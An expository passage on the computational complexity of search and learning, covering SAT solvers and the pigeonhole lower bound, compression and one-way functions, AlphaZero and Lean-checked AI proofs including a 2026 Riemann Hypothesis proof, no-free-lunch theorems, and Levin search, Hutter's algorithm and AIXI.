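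Each step takes little computation, and Nordström reports that solvers try to choose variables so that 99% of assignments come from unit propagation. But solvers accumulate learned clauses very quickly, and each one takes up memory and slows later steps. Solvers delete up to 95% of these clauses over a run, and *Too much information* (2022) argues that this deletion is necessary. CDCL fails when the clauses it learns are so specific that each rules out only a tiny part of the search.

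### Encoding a colouring problem

To use a SAT solver on another problem, we have to express the problem as a formula. Suppose we want to colour the corners of a triangle red, green or blue so that no two corners match. We create a variable for each corner and colour, such as "corner 1 is red", which makes nine variables. The formula needs 12 clauses:

- Three clauses give each corner a colour. For corner 1, the clause is "1 is red or 1 is green or 1 is blue".
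- Nine clauses, one for each side and colour, keep the two ends of a side from matching. For example, "1 is not red or 2 is not red".

We don't need to forbid a corner from having two colours, because we can keep either one. If the solver makes corner 1 red, unit propagation rules out red for the other corners. If it then makes corner 2 green, corner 3 must be blue. After these two decisions, unit propagation has settled the other seven variables.

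The same method turns a graph with v points, e lines and k colours into a formula with vk variables and v + ek clauses. For example, assigning 1,000 program variables to 16 registers, with 5,000 pairs in conflict, requires a formula with 16,000 variables and 81,000 clauses. Solvers handle many formulas far larger than this.

An encoding can also leave useful facts unstated, such as the fact that the colours are interchangeable. Renaming 16 colours can turn one colouring into as many as 21 trillion others, so when no colouring exists, the solver may refute essentially the same attempt many times. We can reduce this repetition by fixing in advance the colours of a group of points that are all joined to one another.

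### Choosing a method

| Feature of the problem | Method to try | Sign of a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| A quick calculation gives a tight limit on the value of any solution in a case | Branch and bound | The gap between the best solution and the bound stops shrinking while unfinished cases pile up |
| A small number of subproblems recur many times | Dynamic programming | The table fills the memory, or the program rarely reuses a stored answer |
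| Small changes have small effects, and a good answer is enough | Local search | Each restart ends at a different solution of very different quality |
| Decisions come in sequence, and outcomes are easier to simulate than to estimate | Monte Carlo tree search | The preferred move keeps changing as the number of simulations grows |
| There are many strict rules, each involving a few variables | Clause learning | Learned clauses stay long, and the solver hardly ever settles a variable for good |

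Running a method on small instances of increasing size is a practical way to test whether it exploits any structure in the problem. If every few extra items double the running time, it probably does not. Trying several methods for a short time each is also worthwhile, and some programs choose among solvers automatically.

One slow run of a solver may only mean that its settings are wrong. Nordström describes a family of formulas about ordered lists on which small changes to the rule for choosing variables seem to change the running time from linear to exponential. Some formulas that are easy in theory take solvers longer than formulas that are provably hard.

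### A proved limit on clause learning

On some formulas, no setting can make clause learning fast. One example is the pigeonhole formula, which puts n + 1 pigeons into n holes with at most one pigeon per hole. Colouring a triangle with two colours is the case n = 2, with corners as pigeons and colours as holes. For 20 holes, the formula has 420 variables and 4,221 clauses, but counting the pigeons and holes is enough to show that it has no solution.

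Haken proved in *The intractability of resolution* (1985) that the shortest resolution proof of this fact grows faster than any polynomial. *The Proof Analysis Problem for Constant-Depth Frege* (2026) states his bound as 2^Ω(n), which means at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c > 0 once n is large enough. The formula's length grows like n³, so the bound is exponential in the cube root of the length.

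A clause-learning solver derives all its learned clauses by resolution, so a run that ends with "no solution" contains a resolution proof. *Narrow Proofs May Be Maximally Long* (2014) notes that the solver's running time therefore can't be less than the length of the shortest such proof it could find. A solver can avoid this limit only by adding another form of reasoning, for example when simplifying the formula before the search.

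Paul Beame and Toniann Pitassi published a simpler proof of Haken's theorem in 1996. They considered only arrangements that fill every hole and leave one pigeon out. For these arrangements, they could replace "pigeon 1 is not in hole 5" with "some other pigeon is in hole 5", and rewrite every clause without negations. They showed that any resolution proof must then contain a long clause, meaning one that mentions a fixed fraction of all the variables. If a proof had only a few long clauses, placing a small number of pigeons would make all of them true, and they would drop out. This would leave a proof for the other pigeons and holes without any long clause, which is impossible. A proof must therefore have exponentially many long clauses.

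Haken's theorem does not depend on P ≠ NP or any other conjecture. It limits only one form of reasoning, so the subexponential algorithms of October 2026 do not contradict it.

### Changing the representation

The pigeonhole problem becomes easy if we write its rules as inequalities. Each variable is 1 if a particular pigeon is in a particular hole and 0 otherwise. The variables for each of the n + 1 pigeons must add up to at least 1, so the total over all variables is at least n + 1. The variables for each of the n holes can add up to at most 1, so the same total is at most n. Adding up these 2n + 1 inequalities gives a contradiction.

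This kind of reasoning, called cutting planes, also allows rounding because the variables are whole numbers. If x, y and z are each 1 when one of three pigeons is in a given hole and 0 when it isn't, the clauses allow no two of them to be 1, so x + y, x + z and y + z are each at most 1. Adding these gives 2(x + y + z) ≤ 3. Halving and rounding down gives x + y + z ≤ 1, so at most one of the three pigeons can be in the hole.

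A program may not find a short proof even when one exists. Nordström reports that Sat4j, a solver based on inequalities, is very fast on the pigeonhole problem when the rules are written as inequalities, but takes exponential time when the same rules are written as clauses. In the *LeanCSP* (2026) experiments, proofs based on inequalities stayed nearly the same size as the number of pigeons grew, while proofs from a SAT solver grew exponentially until the program ran out of time. On a colouring problem that did not involve counting, both kinds of proof grew only linearly.

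Researchers have found other representations that make the pigeonhole problem manageable:

- Extended resolution lets a proof define new variables. In 1976 Stephen Cook used them to remove one pigeon and one hole at a time. If some pigeon is in the last hole, it takes over the last pigeon's place, and the new variables describe the resulting arrangement. Repeating this gives a proof of polynomial length.
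- Ignatiev, Morgado and Marques-Silva (2017), in *On Tackling the Limits of Resolution in SAT Solving*, replace each variable with two, one for "true" and one for "false", which cannot both hold. They then ask how many of the new variables can hold at once. The original formula has a solution exactly when this number equals the number of original variables. For pigeonhole formulas, a polynomial number of steps is enough to show that it falls short.
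- *Solving SAT By Computing A Stable Set Of Points In Clusters* (2025) groups together assignments that differ only in the names of pigeons or holes. A proof for m holes then needs 2m + 1 groups, or 21 for ten holes.

Haken's theorem therefore limits a particular combination of encoding and reasoning steps, and the pigeonhole problem itself is easy. A solver may escape such a limit by changing its representation, but the new representation has to suit the problem. For example, resolution needs exponentially long proofs for some sets of equations about odd and even sums, but solvers can handle these equations quickly by eliminating variables, as in school algebra. This method does not replace counting, however, and *An exponential lower bound for the bit pigeonhole principle* (2026) writes each pigeon's hole as a binary number and proves that resolution still needs exponentially long proofs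 even if it can reason about odd and even sums.

Finding a suitable representation is therefore itself a search problem. Cook's short proof depends on the right definitions, and a program must choose from a vast number of possible ones. A program can scan a formula for hidden counting rules before it starts solving. This works well for pigeonhole formulas, but Nordström thinks a full scan is probably not efficient in general.

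## Learning and compression as shared parts of solvers

A solver can shorten a search by learning which candidates are likely to be right. Suppose a proof has 40 steps and a program can choose among 1,000 moves at each one. If it chooses at random, it finds this proof about once in 10¹²⁰ attempts. If it has learned from other proofs to pick the right move half the time, it needs about a trillion attempts, and if it is right nine times in ten, it needs about 68. The search gets shorter because the program has learned regularities that proofs share, so one learning method can help in every field whose regularities it can find.

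### Learning in Valiant's sense

In 1984 Leslie Valiant defined learning as a computational problem. An unknown rule labels inputs, for example as spam or not spam, and the learner sees labelled examples picked at random from some distribution. A class of rules is learnable if one algorithm works for every rule in the class and every distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must output a program that mislabels at most a fraction ε of new inputs from the same distribution. Its running time must be polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the sizes of the input and the rule.

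A short program that fits many examples will usually predict new ones too. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ programs of at most 1,000 bits, and one that is wrong on more than 1% of inputs has a chance of at most 0.99⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ of fitting 70,000 random examples. The chance that any such program fits them all is at most the product of these two numbers, which is below one in 10,000. A learner that finds a 1,000-bit program fitting every example can therefore be almost certain that the program is at least 99% accurate. The program also compresses the data, since its 1,000 bits are enough to reproduce 70,000 yes-or-no labels from the inputs.

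So 70,000 examples are enough, but the learner still has to find the program among about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates. If P = NP, it could do so efficiently. The question "Is there a circuit with at most s gates that fits all these examples?" is in NP, because the circuit is a short certificate. The learner could find the smallest s for which the answer is yes, then determine the circuit's description one bit at a time, checking at each bit whether some completion still fits the examples. Every rule that a small circuit computes would then be learnable. Impagliazzo could therefore write that machines in Algorithmica, his world where P = NP, would find the simplest program that reproduces an expert's decisions.

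If one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can learn all these rules. Cryptographers can use a one-way function to build functions that are easy to compute with a short secret key, but whose outputs look random to any efficient program without the key. An efficient learner with millions of examples would still do no better than guessing, even though a short program fits them all.

### Kolmogorov complexity

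The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line program can print it. Most strings cannot be compressed much. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻⁹ programs of at most n − 10 bits, so fewer than one in 500 n-bit strings can be output by a program at least ten bits shorter than the string.

No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string. If one could, a short program could go through all strings in order and print the first with a complexity above a million bits. That program would describe the string in far fewer than a million bits, which contradicts the string's complexity.

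A time limit removes this obstacle. The time-bounded complexity Kᵗ(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t(n) steps, where n is the length of x. A computer can find it by running every program of up to about n bits for t(n) steps, which takes exponential time. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu and Pass, 2020) reports that Soviet researchers in the 1960s thought computing Kᵗ(x) might require brute-force search.

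Predicting data and compressing it draw on the same knowledge. Suppose each bit in a file repeats the previous one nine times in ten. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression technique, stores a symbol predicted with probability p in about log₂(1/p) bits. A repeat, predicted with probability 0.9, takes 0.15 bits and a change takes 3.3, so the average is 0.47 bits and the file shrinks by more than half. We can also use a good compressor to predict the next symbol by adding each possible symbol to the file, compressing each version, and choosing the symbol that gives the shortest result.

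### One-way functions and the limits of prediction

In 1990 Impagliazzo and Levin studied a very general form of prediction, which they called universal extrapolation. Suppose a polynomial-time program M uses random bits to produce a string, and we see only the beginning of that string. The task is to sample a continuation with the same probabilities as M. Impagliazzo and Levin proved that this is feasible for every such M exactly when one-way functions do not exist.

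One direction uses the function that takes M's random bits and outputs the beginning of M's string. If there are no one-way functions, an efficient algorithm can reverse this function and find random bits that would have produced the beginning we saw. Running M on those bits gives a continuation. To get the probabilities right, the algorithm has to choose almost evenly among all the suitable bits, which is also possible if there are no one-way functions. The other direction uses one-way functions to build pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short random seed into a longer string. No efficient program can distinguish this string from random bits, so none can usefully extrapolate it.

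Liu and Pass connected one-way functions to compression by proving that one-way functions exist exactly when Kᵗ is mildly hard on average. "Mildly hard on average" means that, for some polynomial p, every efficient randomised algorithm gets Kᵗ wrong on at least a fraction 1/p(n) of n-bit strings, for all large enough n. The theorem holds for every polynomial time limit t(n) of at least (1 + ε)n, for any fixed ε > 0.

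To get a one-way function from the hardness of Kᵗ, the proof uses a function that takes a number ℓ and a string, runs the first ℓ bits of the string as a program for t(n) steps, and outputs ℓ and the result. Anyone who could reverse this function could compute Kᵗ(z) by trying each length in turn to find the shortest program that prints z. A counting argument shows that if the reversal nearly always worked, this method would succeed on nearly all strings.

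The converse uses a pseudorandom generator. Its outputs have low complexity, because each can be described by its seed and the generator's code, while nearly all random strings have high complexity. An algorithm that always computed Kᵗ correctly could therefore tell the two apart. An algorithm that sometimes errs is harder to use, because the generator's outputs are so rare that the algorithm could be wrong on all of them. Liu and Pass solved this by designing a generator whose outputs are spread widely enough among all strings that an algorithm that rarely errs cannot be wrong on all of them.

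The problem is only "mildly" hard because few strings can be compressed. Always answering "n", the string's length, is within about 20 bits of the truth for all but roughly one 1,000-bit string in a million. The hard part is recognising the rare strings with a hidden pattern. Liu and Pass show that any efficient algorithm that does slightly better than this trivial guess could break one-way functions.

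Data from real sources usually has far more pattern than a random string. *On one-way functions and the average time complexity of almost-optimal compression* (2024) covers such sources. It shows that one-way functions exist exactly when almost-optimal compression is hard on average for some distribution that an efficient program can sample from. Without one-way functions, an efficient program could compress data from any such distribution almost as well as possible.

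These theorems show that many tasks have prediction and compression in common, but they also imply limits on both. If one-way functions exist, as most cryptographers believe, no efficient learner can find every pattern that a short program produces, so a practical learner has to be suited to the patterns in its data.

### How AlphaZero combines learning with search

DeepMind's AlphaZero, which the company introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from nothing but the rules. The machine-learning researcher Gaël Varoquaux contrasts it with systems that learn by imitating people, which have difficulty surpassing them. AlphaZero produces its own training examples by playing against itself:

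1. A neural network takes the current position and outputs a probability for each legal move and a value between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win).
2. Monte Carlo tree search explores about 800 lines of play. Its bonus for rarely tried moves is larger for moves to which the network gives a high probability, and the network's value replaces the random games.
3. The program chooses a move in proportion to how often the search visited it.
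4. When the game ends, the program labels every position in it with the final result.
5. Training shifts the network's move probabilities towards the search's visit counts and its values towards the final results. The improved network then plays the next games.

Suppose the network gives a capture a probability of 60% and a quiet move 10%. The search follows the capture, finds that the opponent's reply wins the queen, and so spends 500 of its 800 visits on the quiet move. Training then pushes the quiet move's probability from 10% towards 62.5% (500/800). In similar positions, the network will give the quiet move a higher probability from the start, and the search can use its visits to look further ahead.

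In 2018 DeepMind reported that AlphaZero had won 155 games and lost 6 in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, then the leading chess program. Learning allowed AlphaZero to play better while examining far fewer positions, about 60,000 a second compared with about 60 million for Stockfish, although AlphaZero ran on chips designed for neural networks.

AlphaZero's method does not guarantee good play in every position. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained programs to find weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program built on similar principles that plays far better than any human. Their programs won more than 97% of games against KataGo, using strategies that ordinary human players would easily beat. KataGo's training games had rarely included the positions these strategies produced.

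### Learned proposals with a proof checker

AlphaZero needs an exact simulator and a clear result for each game. Mathematics can supply both if the proofs are written in Lean, a language whose checker tests every logical step. Hindustan Times contrasts AI models, which are statistical, with this checker, which follows rules literally and is therefore suited to judging proofs.

DeepMind's AlphaProof (2024) treats proving a theorem as a game. A position is the list of statements still to prove, a move is one step in Lean, and a complete proof is a win. A network proposes steps, a tree search explores them, Lean rejects the invalid ones, and the network trains on the successful proofs. A language model translated about a million problems into Lean to provide enough practice. Faulty translations did little harm because a correct proof of the wrong statement is still a useful training example.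 At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems after people had translated them into Lean. Some took up to three days, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions that many have Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the rest could contain errors. Readers can therefore rely much more on the formal proofs than on the others, although the same model wrote both.

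### The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero. If it is true, the number of primes up to a given size always stays close to its expected value. Alpöge published only a four-page note and the Lean code. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives the code's size as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files.

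The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, said they had "full confidence" in the proof. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes the state of the checks on the morning of 22 November.

| Question | State on 22 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Does every step follow? | Lean's own checker accepted every file, and four independent checkers accepted the exported proof |
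| Does the proof assume anything extra? | No, it uses only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Does it prove the right statement? | Two tools matched the theorem to Mathlib's definition, which mathematicians had also read |
| Does Lean's official checker accept the exported proof as a whole? | Still running |
| Does it cover the generalised hypothesis? | Only for one family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions |
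| Can anyone explain the whole proof? | No, not even Alpöge |

The checkers are very unlikely to all share a bug. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two of them have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. People still had to confirm that the formal statement was the intended one, but the definition of the Riemann Hypothesis is short enough to read. It is reasonable to treat the hypothesis as proved.

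Understanding the proof will take longer. Alpöge chose not to publish a prose version of more than 250,000 pages. The Clay Mathematics Institute will award its million-dollar prize for the problem only after publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that one team has compressed the code to about 76,000 lines. If other mathematicians confirm this, more than 99% of the original was unnecessary, and the shortest proof could be even smaller.

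### What the proofs show about a hard search problem

Finding proofs of limited length is NP-complete. The Riemann Hypothesis is a single instance of that problem, so its proof neither contradicts the NP-completeness result nor provides evidence that P = NP.

The proof illustrates how much longer it can take to find a proof than to check it. Alpöge and Claude worked for about six weeks, while HeadTopics reports that one independent checker took about 28 minutes to accept the result and another took about three minutes. Exhaustive search could not have found a proof of even 76,000 lines, so the proposals must have exploited a great deal of structure.

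Much of that structure came from earlier mathematics. Alpöge's argument derives from Stepanov's method, which had settled a similar question about curves. Alpöge wrote that he steered the work towards a promising analogy and that Claude then far outpaced him. According to the European Mathematical Society (2026), OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow followed a strategy close to one three mathematicians had suggested. Famous conjectures also tend to have many links to existing theory. A random formula with a proof of the same length would have no such links, so these successes give no reason to expect that a model could find its proof.

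Experts misjudged how hard this instance was. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes the leading mathematician Terence Tao as saying 35 days before the announcement that the problem needed something beyond current AI, "maybe 2050". As with 3-SAT, people's long failure to solve the problem was weak evidence about what a different kind of solver could do.

People disagree about how far the success extends to other fields. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, argued that the same methods should make AI very good at anything it can definitely test. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that such ability does not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so a system could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. The two views agree about tasks that can be tested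 quickly and reliably. No program can check thousands of wedding plans overnight, so a system has to rely more on what it learns from people.

### A theorem about learning human behaviour

The best-known attempt to prove that human-level AI is out of reach concerns learning from people. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to prove that using machine learning to build a system with human-like cognition is intractable. They conclude that such a system is astronomically unlikely to appear within the next few decades.

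Their argument imagines an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, with ideal resources. She can sample from a distribution D of situations and the ways people behave in them. Her data contain no errors, she can use any learning method, present or future, and human cognition is assumed to be a computation, so a suitable program exists. Given a length limit K, she must find a program A of at most K bits such that

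Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

Here s is a random situation, n measures its size, B is the set of all behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of behaviours people might show in s. If 10 of 1,000 behaviours are human-like, random guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and A only has to do slightly better. The margin ε(n) can be as small as one over a polynomial in n. Dr. Ingenia may fail on most attempts, provided her chance of success is also at least one over a polynomial in n.

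The proof starts from a problem that Shuichi Hirahara showed to be NP-hard in 2022. We can sample inputs with yes-or-no labels, and we know that either some short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin flip. We have to decide which is true. If Dr. Ingenia had an efficient method, we could run it on the samples and test the resulting program on new ones. A program that beat chance would show that the first case holds, and repeated failure would point to the second. An efficient learner would therefore solve an NP-hard problem. Van Rooij and colleagues call the learning task provably infeasible, but this conclusion depends on the unproven assumption that NP-hard problems have no efficient randomised algorithms.

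Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, accepts that assumption but objects to the use of D. The introduction describes D as the distribution of human behaviour, but the reduction needs a learner that works for every distribution an efficient program can sample from. A method could therefore succeed on human behaviour and fail on Hirahara's instances. The theorem shows only that no efficient method learns everything a short program can compute. Researchers have known this, under similar assumptions, since the 1980s.

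Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to show that the argument proves too much. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would make classifying these photographs intractable, yet neural networks have done it well since 2012. The same reasoning would also make it intractable to learn to tell bright images from dark ones. He compares the mistake to calling a particular SAT formula hard because SAT is NP-complete.

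Van Rooij and colleagues argue that Dr. Ingenia's ideal conditions make their result a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. Guerzhoy replies that the proof makes her task easier in some ways but may make it harder in another, by requiring her method to work for arbitrary distributions. Her ideal data therefore do not guarantee a lower bound.

A possible repair is to find some part of human behaviour that is as hard to learn as Hirahara's instances. People can carry out algorithms, including ciphers, so the data could contain outputs that no efficient learner can predict. Guerzhoy doubts that this would help much. People have little working memory and usually write down intermediate steps, which make the algorithm easier to learn if the data include them. The algorithms they follow may also resemble published code. A system cannot predict what someone will write when they encrypt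 a message with a secret random key, but it does not need to do this to be human-like.

Anyone repairing the proof would also have to consider a learner's inductive bias, its built-in preference for some patterns over others. Convolutional networks, for example, learn easily from photographs because their design suits the structure of images. Guerzhoy does not claim that anyone will find a suitable bias for human behaviour in general, or that learning it is tractable. To show that learning it is intractable, someone would have to define human-like behaviour precisely and prove that the distribution of that behaviour is hard to learn.

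## Solving a problem whose type is not known in advance

Each method described so far exploits some feature of the problem, such as a tight bound, recurring subproblems, or patterns a learner has seen before. When nobody can tell which of these features a new problem has, we might look for one method that works well on everything, or divide our time among several methods.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

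Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, considered methods that learn about a problem only by testing candidates. An unknown function gives each candidate a score, and there are finitely many candidates and possible scores. A method can use all the scores it has seen to choose which candidate to test next. They proved that, averaged over every possible function, all methods perform equally well after the same number of tests, not counting repeats. This holds for any measure of performance that depends only on the scores seen.

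In a small example, three candidates, A, B and C, each score 0 or 1, so there are eight possible functions. The table shows how many tests each of two search orders needs to find a 1.

| Scores of A, B, C | Order A, B, C | Order C, B, A |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | Never | Never |
| 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 |
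| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both orders find a 1 on the first test for four functions, on the second for two, on the third for one, and never for the remaining function. The other four orders give the same counts. Over the seven functions that contain a 1, each order takes an average of 11/7, or about 1.57, tests.

Changing the order in response to the scores doesn't help. Suppose a method tests all three candidates and gets the scores 0, 1, 1. If we know the method, we know which candidate it tests first, so that candidate must score 0. We also know which candidate it tests after a 0, so that one must score 1, and the last must also score 1. Each of the eight possible sequences of scores therefore comes from exactly one function. Every method produces the same eight sequences, but from different functions, so all methods have the same average. The argument works for any number of candidates and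 scores.

Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the average number of tests needed to find a solution as (N + 1)/(n + 1) when n of N candidates are solutions. With one solution among a million candidates, every method needs about 500,000 tests on average.

### When the theorem applies

Igel and Toussaint also prove that all methods tie exactly when any two functions with the same scores in a different arrangement are equally likely. In the example, the functions 1, 0, 0 and 0, 1, 0 and 0, 0, 1 must all have the same probability. If a lone 1 is more likely to be at A than at C, and the other functions remain equally likely, it is better to test A before C.

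Many real problems break this condition because similar candidates have similar scores. Suppose a machine has a million settings in a row, neighbouring settings differ by at most one point, and we need one that scores 500. If a setting scores 0, none of the 499 settings on either side of it can score 500, so we can skip them. Shuffling the scores would usually put very different ones next to each other, which the one-point limit rules out.

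Very few sets of functions meet the condition, even if all the functions in a set are equally likely. By Igel and Toussaint's formula, only 15 of the 255 possible sets meet it for three candidates with scores of 0 or 1, and only 31 of 65,535 for four. These counts are weak evidence about practice, because real problems are not random sets of functions. Also, when a set fails the condition, some method is guaranteed an advantage, but that advantage may be tiny. In *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, Sroka (2026) tried all 24 search orders on the 16 functions for four candidates. The results were consistent with the theorem, but stable differences between the orders appeared when he replaced the functions with their sums and differences.

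The theorem does not cover solvers that can read a description of the problem. Wolpert and Macready exclude branch and bound, for instance, because it uses the costs of partial solutions. The theorem also does not cover clause-learning SAT solvers, because they use the clauses as well as testing assignments.

### A preference for simple worlds

In 1996 Wolpert proved a similar theorem about learning. If we average over every way of labelling the data, each learner gets 50% of unseen yes-or-no labels right. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) reply in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that nearly all these labellings are random noise that cannot be compressed. They used neural networks to compress the labels of real datasets, which ruled out with very high confidence that those labels were random.

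Goldblum and colleagues also found that neural networks favour simple patterns. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas. Even language models with random weights generated simple sequences far more often than complex ones. Networks designed for photographs also learned well from tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, after the researchers laid out each row as an image.

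Ray Solomonoff had made this preference precise in the 1960s. His prior gives each program of l bits a weight of 2⁻ˡ. The probability of a string is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with it. A string with low Kolmogorov complexity is likely because its shortest program has a large weight.

To predict the next bit of a sequence, we give each program a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is its length in bits. We discard every program that disagrees with the bits so far and predict the bit output by the programs with more total weight. Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining weight. If a program of K bits produces the sequence, we never discard it, so the remaining weight never falls below 2⁻ᴷ. The total starts at no more than 1, so we make at most K mistakes, however long the sequence is. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states this bound for every sequence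 of bits that a program can produce.

Methods no longer perform equally well on average if problems follow Solomonoff's prior, which gives more weight to problems with short descriptions. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves that some learners then have an advantage, though it may be small. The advantage for search can also be small. "Only 481732 opens this lock" is a short description, but a solver without the number may still have to try most of the combinations.

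A simple pattern can also be hard to find, like the one behind the output of a good cipher. Solomonoff's own method is no help in practice because no algorithm can compute his prior exactly.

### Levin's universal search

A solver can avoid choosing a method by running several at once. *Algorithmic Information Theory* starts with two methods that share a computer equally until one of them finds the answer. This takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone. In 1973 Leonid Levin extended the idea to all possible programs, for problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. One version works as follows:

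1. Set i to 1.
2. Run each program of l bits, for every l up to i, for 2^(i − l) steps, including the time to check its output.
3. If an output passes the check, stop and return it.
4. Otherwise, add 1 to i and go back to step 2.

Each extra bit in a program halves the time it gets, so a program of l bits gets a 2⁻ˡ share of each round. The programs are coded so that none is the beginning of another, which means the shares add up to at most 1. Round i therefore takes at most 2ⁱ steps.

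Suppose some program of l bits finds a solution in time t, including the time to check it. If all programs run in parallel, universal search finishes within 2ˡ × t. Restarting the programs in every round, as in the version above, can make the search up to four times slower. The table shows the parallel bound when the program needs one millisecond.

| Length of the program | Time for universal search |
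|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1 second |
| 20 bits | 17 minutes |
| 30 bits | 12 days |
| 40 bits | 35 years |
| 100 bits | 4 × 10¹⁹ years |

A hundred bits is only about 12 typed characters. But the factor 2ˡ does not depend on the size of the input, so complexity theory ignores it as a constant. If P = NP, Levin's search finds a satisfying assignment in polynomial time whenever one exists. If the October 2026 algorithms for 3-SAT are correct, Levin's search, which dates from 1973, runs in subexponential time on satisfiable formulas. Neither fact helps anyone solve formulas in practice. On an unsatisfiable formula, the search never stops, because no output can pass the check.

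### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Many problems have no known quick check, such as counting the solutions of a formula. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, replaces the check with a proof. His algorithm starts from a formal specification of the problem and runs three processes at once:

- One process uses 10% of the time to list all possible proofs. It collects every program that a proof shows to be correct and to finish within a stated time bound.
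- Another uses 10% to calculate those time bounds for the current input.
- The third uses 80% to run the program with the lowest bound so far. It allows 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, until a program finishes.

Let p be any program with such a proof, t(x) its time bound on input x, and s(x) the time needed to calculate that bound. Hutter proves that his algorithm takes at most

5 × t(x) + d × s(x) + c,

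where d and c depend on p but not on x. The factor of 5 comes from the third process. Because its limits double, its runs add up to at most 4 × t(x) steps once it knows the bound, and it has only 80% of the machine's time. If someone could prove that a much faster way to multiply matrices exists, Hutter's algorithm would already be at most about five times slower on large enough matrices, without anyone telling it the method.

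The constant c is enormous because the algorithm may have to go through every shorter proof before it reaches the right one. For a proof of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, Hutter estimates that c is more than 10³⁰⁰ steps. A machine that solves many instances of the same problem needs to run these steps only once, but it could never finish them. Hutter asks whether searching for the programs that are fastest on very large inputs typically leads to programs that are slow at practical sizes. The new 3-SAT algorithms are another example, since they overtake older methods only on impossibly large formulas.

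### AIXI and AIXItl

An agent in an unfamiliar environment may not even have a stated problem. It has to learn from experience what its actions do and which ones bring rewards. In 2000 Hutter proposed AIXI, a theoretical agent that applies Solomonoff's prior to this situation. AIXI considers every program q that could be producing its observations and rewards, and chooses the plan π that maximises

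Σ 2^(−l(q)) × V(q, π).

The sum covers the programs that fit everything the agent has seen. The length of q in bits is l(q), and V(q, π) is the total future reward if q is the true environment and the agent follows π. Suppose the agent has one choice left and two programs fit its history. A 10-bit program gives a reward of 1 for the left door and 0 for the right. A 12-bit program gives 0 for the left door and 3 for the right. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the relative weighted rewards are 4 × 1 = 4 for the left door and 1 × 3 = 3 for the right, and AIXI chooses the left.

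Genewein and colleagues explain that no agent can expect more reward than AIXI on average over all computable environments, if simpler environments count for more. But AIXI's choices can't be computed exactly, and its optimality depends on the programming language in which simplicity is measured as program length. Changing the language adds at most a fixed number of mistakes in prediction, but *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that the wrong language can make AIXI act very badly. For example, it can give so much weight to environments where departing from a habit brings disaster that AIXI never departs from it, and so never discovers that the danger isn't real. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that deliberate exploration can reduce this problem.

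AIXItl is a version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps to choose an action. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it can obtain. AIXItl accepts a program only if there is a proof of limited length that the program never overestimates this reward. It then takes the action with the highest estimate among the accepted programs.

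According to *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, AIXItl first searches for proofs, which takes time exponential in the permitted proof length. It then takes time proportional to 2ˡ × t to choose each action, where l is the maximum program length in bits and t is the maximum time a program may take per action. With 100-bit programs that need a millisecond per action, each choice would take about 4 × 10¹⁹ years. AIXItl can match any program within its limits that has the required proof, but its slowness makes it a poor guide to what a real machine could do.

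### Making the constant smaller

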